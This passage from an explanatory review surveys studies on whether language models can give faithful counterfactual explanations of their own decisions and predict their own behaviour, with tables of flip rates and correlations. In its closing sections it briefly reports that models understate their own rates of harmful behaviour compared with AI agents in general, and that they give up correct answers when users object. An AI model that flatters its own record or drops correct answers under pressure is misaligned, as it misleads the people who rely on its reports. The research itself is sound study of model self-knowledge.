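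The request for a counterfactual might also have been badly worded. The researchers tried 20 versions of each prompt with Llama 3.3 70B on the house prices, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and close. Three other distance measures gave the same pattern. (The paper describes this as a test on house prices too, but its baseline figures match the income results.)

Some models did have trouble with the arithmetic. In 1,000 trials, the researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The four models that don't write out their reasoning before answering scored between 58% and 72%, so they may often have misjudged which change was smallest. The two versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored at least 98%, and o3 was right every time. Yet 60% of o3's small changes to houses didn't flip its decision, so it must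 have lacked something other than arithmetic.

DeepSeek-R1 70B's most likely weakness is in predicting its own decisions. The researchers read 30 of its reasoning texts about house prices. In them, the model compared several possible changes and measured them correctly, but it discussed what makes houses expensive in general and didn't consider how it would classify the altered house.

A further prompt told the model to propose a change, predict its own answer in a new conversation, adjust the change accordingly, and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one response, the model started with a 10,000-square-foot house that it had valued at more than $1.5 million, and predicted that reducing the size to 9,500 square feet would bring the price below $1.5 million. Mayne and his co-authors point out that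 standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in other conversations.

### Larger models and edited text

Language models do much better when they can edit ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to flip its own answer, and classified the edited version afresh. The table shows how often the edits flipped the decision, with model sizes in billions of weights.

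| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all the settings they tried, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and his co-authors, by contrast, saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. The two findings are compatible because most of the rise occurs among small models. The smallest model in the 2025 study had 27 billion weights, and the flip rate hardly changes between Qwen's 32B and 72B versions. The lowest scores may also arise because a model calls nearly every review positive, so it rarely flips its own answer, however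 well it edits.

Llama 3.1 70B flipped its decision on 82% of film reviews, while its close relative Llama 3.3 70B flipped its decision on only 10% to 25% of cases in the tabular tasks. Size can't explain this difference, because both models have 70 billion parameters. Both prompts asked for a minimal change.

Much of this difference comes from the kind of edit. In one example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the model rewrites a "dull, predictable" film as an "engaging, enjoyable" one. Replacing a word with its opposite moves the review well into the other class, and anyone who knows English can predict the effect. A house's size of 8,000 square feet has no opposite, so the model can change it by the right amount only if it can locate its own threshold on the scale.

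The studies also measured closeness differently. Kalyvas and his co-authors used

closeness = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text).

Qwen 72B's edited reviews averaged 0.78, so the edits changed about a fifth of the text. Changing a twentieth might have been enough, but nobody can test every possible edit of a review. The high flip rates are therefore best compared with the 96% to 98% validity in the tabular tasks when a change of any size was acceptable. They show that the larger models can cross their own decision boundary, but not how far past it the edits go.

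Some results suggest the same trade-off between validity and closeness. In one variant, the model first listed the words responsible for its decision and then changed as few of them as possible. Qwen 72B's edits to film reviews became smaller, with closeness rising to 0.89, but they flipped the decision 83% of the time instead of 94%. Llama 70B's edits also became smaller, but they flipped the decision more often.

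### When the model has to reach a particular answer

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered a question, the researchers chose a different option and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the changed case in a separate request.

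In one question, a patient weighing 50 kg needed a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, correctly answered 1,500 units. To change its answer to the target of 3,000 units, it rewrote the question with a weight of 100 kg, and its answer changed as intended. In a question about a man with an inflamed bowel, GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female, but its answer stayed the same.

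The researchers counted a counterfactual as valid only if the answer changed to the target and the change was plausible and small. By this standard, 228 of 900 attempts (25%) were valid. In 385 of the others, the answer didn't change. The model changed too much of the case in 175, restated the target answer in 104, and produced unreadable output in 8. According to Purkayastha and colleagues, the attempts that changed too much did alter the answer. Counting them as successes, as a plain validity test would, raises the rate to about 45%.

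This task is harder than flipping a yes-or-no decision because there are five options and the model has to cross the boundary with a particular one. The researchers simply chose the first option that differed from the model's original answer. For some patients, no small change may lead to that option. A model that made a large change would then fail the test even if it had found the closest counterfactual.

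Medical knowledge alone wasn't enough to produce valid counterfactuals. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered 82% of the original questions correctly, but only 10% of its counterfactuals were valid. MedGemma answered 87% correctly, and 63% of its counterfactuals were valid. These rates are rough because the models' answers varied somewhat from run to run, and GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 changes without a clinician checking its judgments. The models were also mostly small or specialised, and some date from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

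### Explanations that help to predict decisions

A language model that cannot locate its decision boundary may still give useful information about how it decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the time.

Each model decided a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision in its own words. Five other models then tried to predict its decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. The researchers calculated

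normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation removes a third of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The average gain was largest on a diabetes dataset, at 43%, and smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%.

This result is consistent with the failures in the 2025 study. An explanation such as "I gave most weight to her age" helps someone guess what the model will decide about a patient ten years older, but it doesn't reveal the age at which the decision changes. The predictors also only had to choose between two answers, often for cases well away from the boundary. The researchers had sorted numbers such as age into broad groups, so the predictors never had to judge the effect of a difference of a year or two.

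Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. This explanation implied a decision boundary that ignores sex, but GPT-5.2 swerved when the researchers tested a counterfactual with the men and women swapped.

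The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. These replacements made the gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. Models that reason at length before answering could draw on that reasoning in their explanations, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way, also showed an advantage of 1.7 points.

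### Do newer models know when they will change their answer?

Two studies from August and September 2026 tested newer models, but neither mapped a complete decision boundary. One of them, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, including whether a stated edit to a prompt would change their answer.

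In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The edit adds a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one less than the original problem implies. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that they would ignore the note and still answer 623. GPT-5.5 instead answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini did so in all ten. Claude did so in three, so its prediction was right for most runs.

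Because a model that rarely changes its answer could score well by always predicting no change, Zeng and colleagues define

skill = score − score of a simple rule that ignores the particular example.

A skill of 0 means the model's predictions are no better than the simple rule's. DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model than GPT-5.5, had the highest average skill, 0.147. This average is somewhat inflated, because the simple rule scores zero by definition on two of the nine tasks. In one of those two, the model writes a small edit to flip its own answer. Every successful flip counts as skill, and the score doesn't measure how much smaller the edit could have been.

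Some of the errors may be unavoidable because the researchers ran each prompt only once when ranking the 18 models, so a few of the "flips" could be random variation that no model could predict. The wording of the questions mattered little. For six models on five tasks, the average raw score stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 across all four versions of the wording.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The 12 entries in their comparison included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across many situations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

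| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

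The behaviour of other AI systems thus predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own account did. The leading models described their own behaviour no more accurately than the smaller ones. Models also estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

The two studies asked for different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the advantage that Mayne, Kang and their co-authors found. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a general forecast about a whole type of situation. In the other study, a model explained one decision as it was making it, and a different model made the forecast. A model could have a little private information about the decision it is making and almost none about how it generally behaves. The advantage was also only a few points, and Zeng and her co-authors did not consistently find it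 when they trained models to predict flips. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

None of these studies covers a model released since September 2026, and none repeats the complete 2025 mapping on a 2026 model. The evidence that language models misjudge the size of the smallest change that would flip their answers therefore comes from an older generation of models. There is evidence of a related weakness in newer models, which often can't tell whether a given change will flip their answer.

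### Training the model or running it

Training can reduce this weakness. Zeng and her co-authors rewarded three open models for correct predictions about themselves, and average skill rose in all three. But training also changes the model. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, that behaviour shifted, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before training. Zeng's group had also worked out the correct answers before training, but found no significant difference when they updated those answers during training, probably because the training changed the models only slightly.

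A simpler option for a bank that can run its model is to treat the model's reply as a suggestion and test it. Zeng's group did something similar to produce their training examples. They had one language model propose an edit to a prompt, ran the edited prompt through the model under study, and sent the edit back for revision if it failed to flip the answer. They discarded the edits that never worked.

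For tabular data, the same approach can locate the boundary precisely. If a larger house never gets a lower valuation, at most five runs will find the threshold among the 20 floor areas in the house-price data, with the other features fixed. Finding the closest counterfactual across all four features might take up to 1,600 runs, which is still practical. For free text, repeated testing can confirm that an edit works and may find a shorter one, but the result remains a weak counterfactual because there are too many smaller edits to test.
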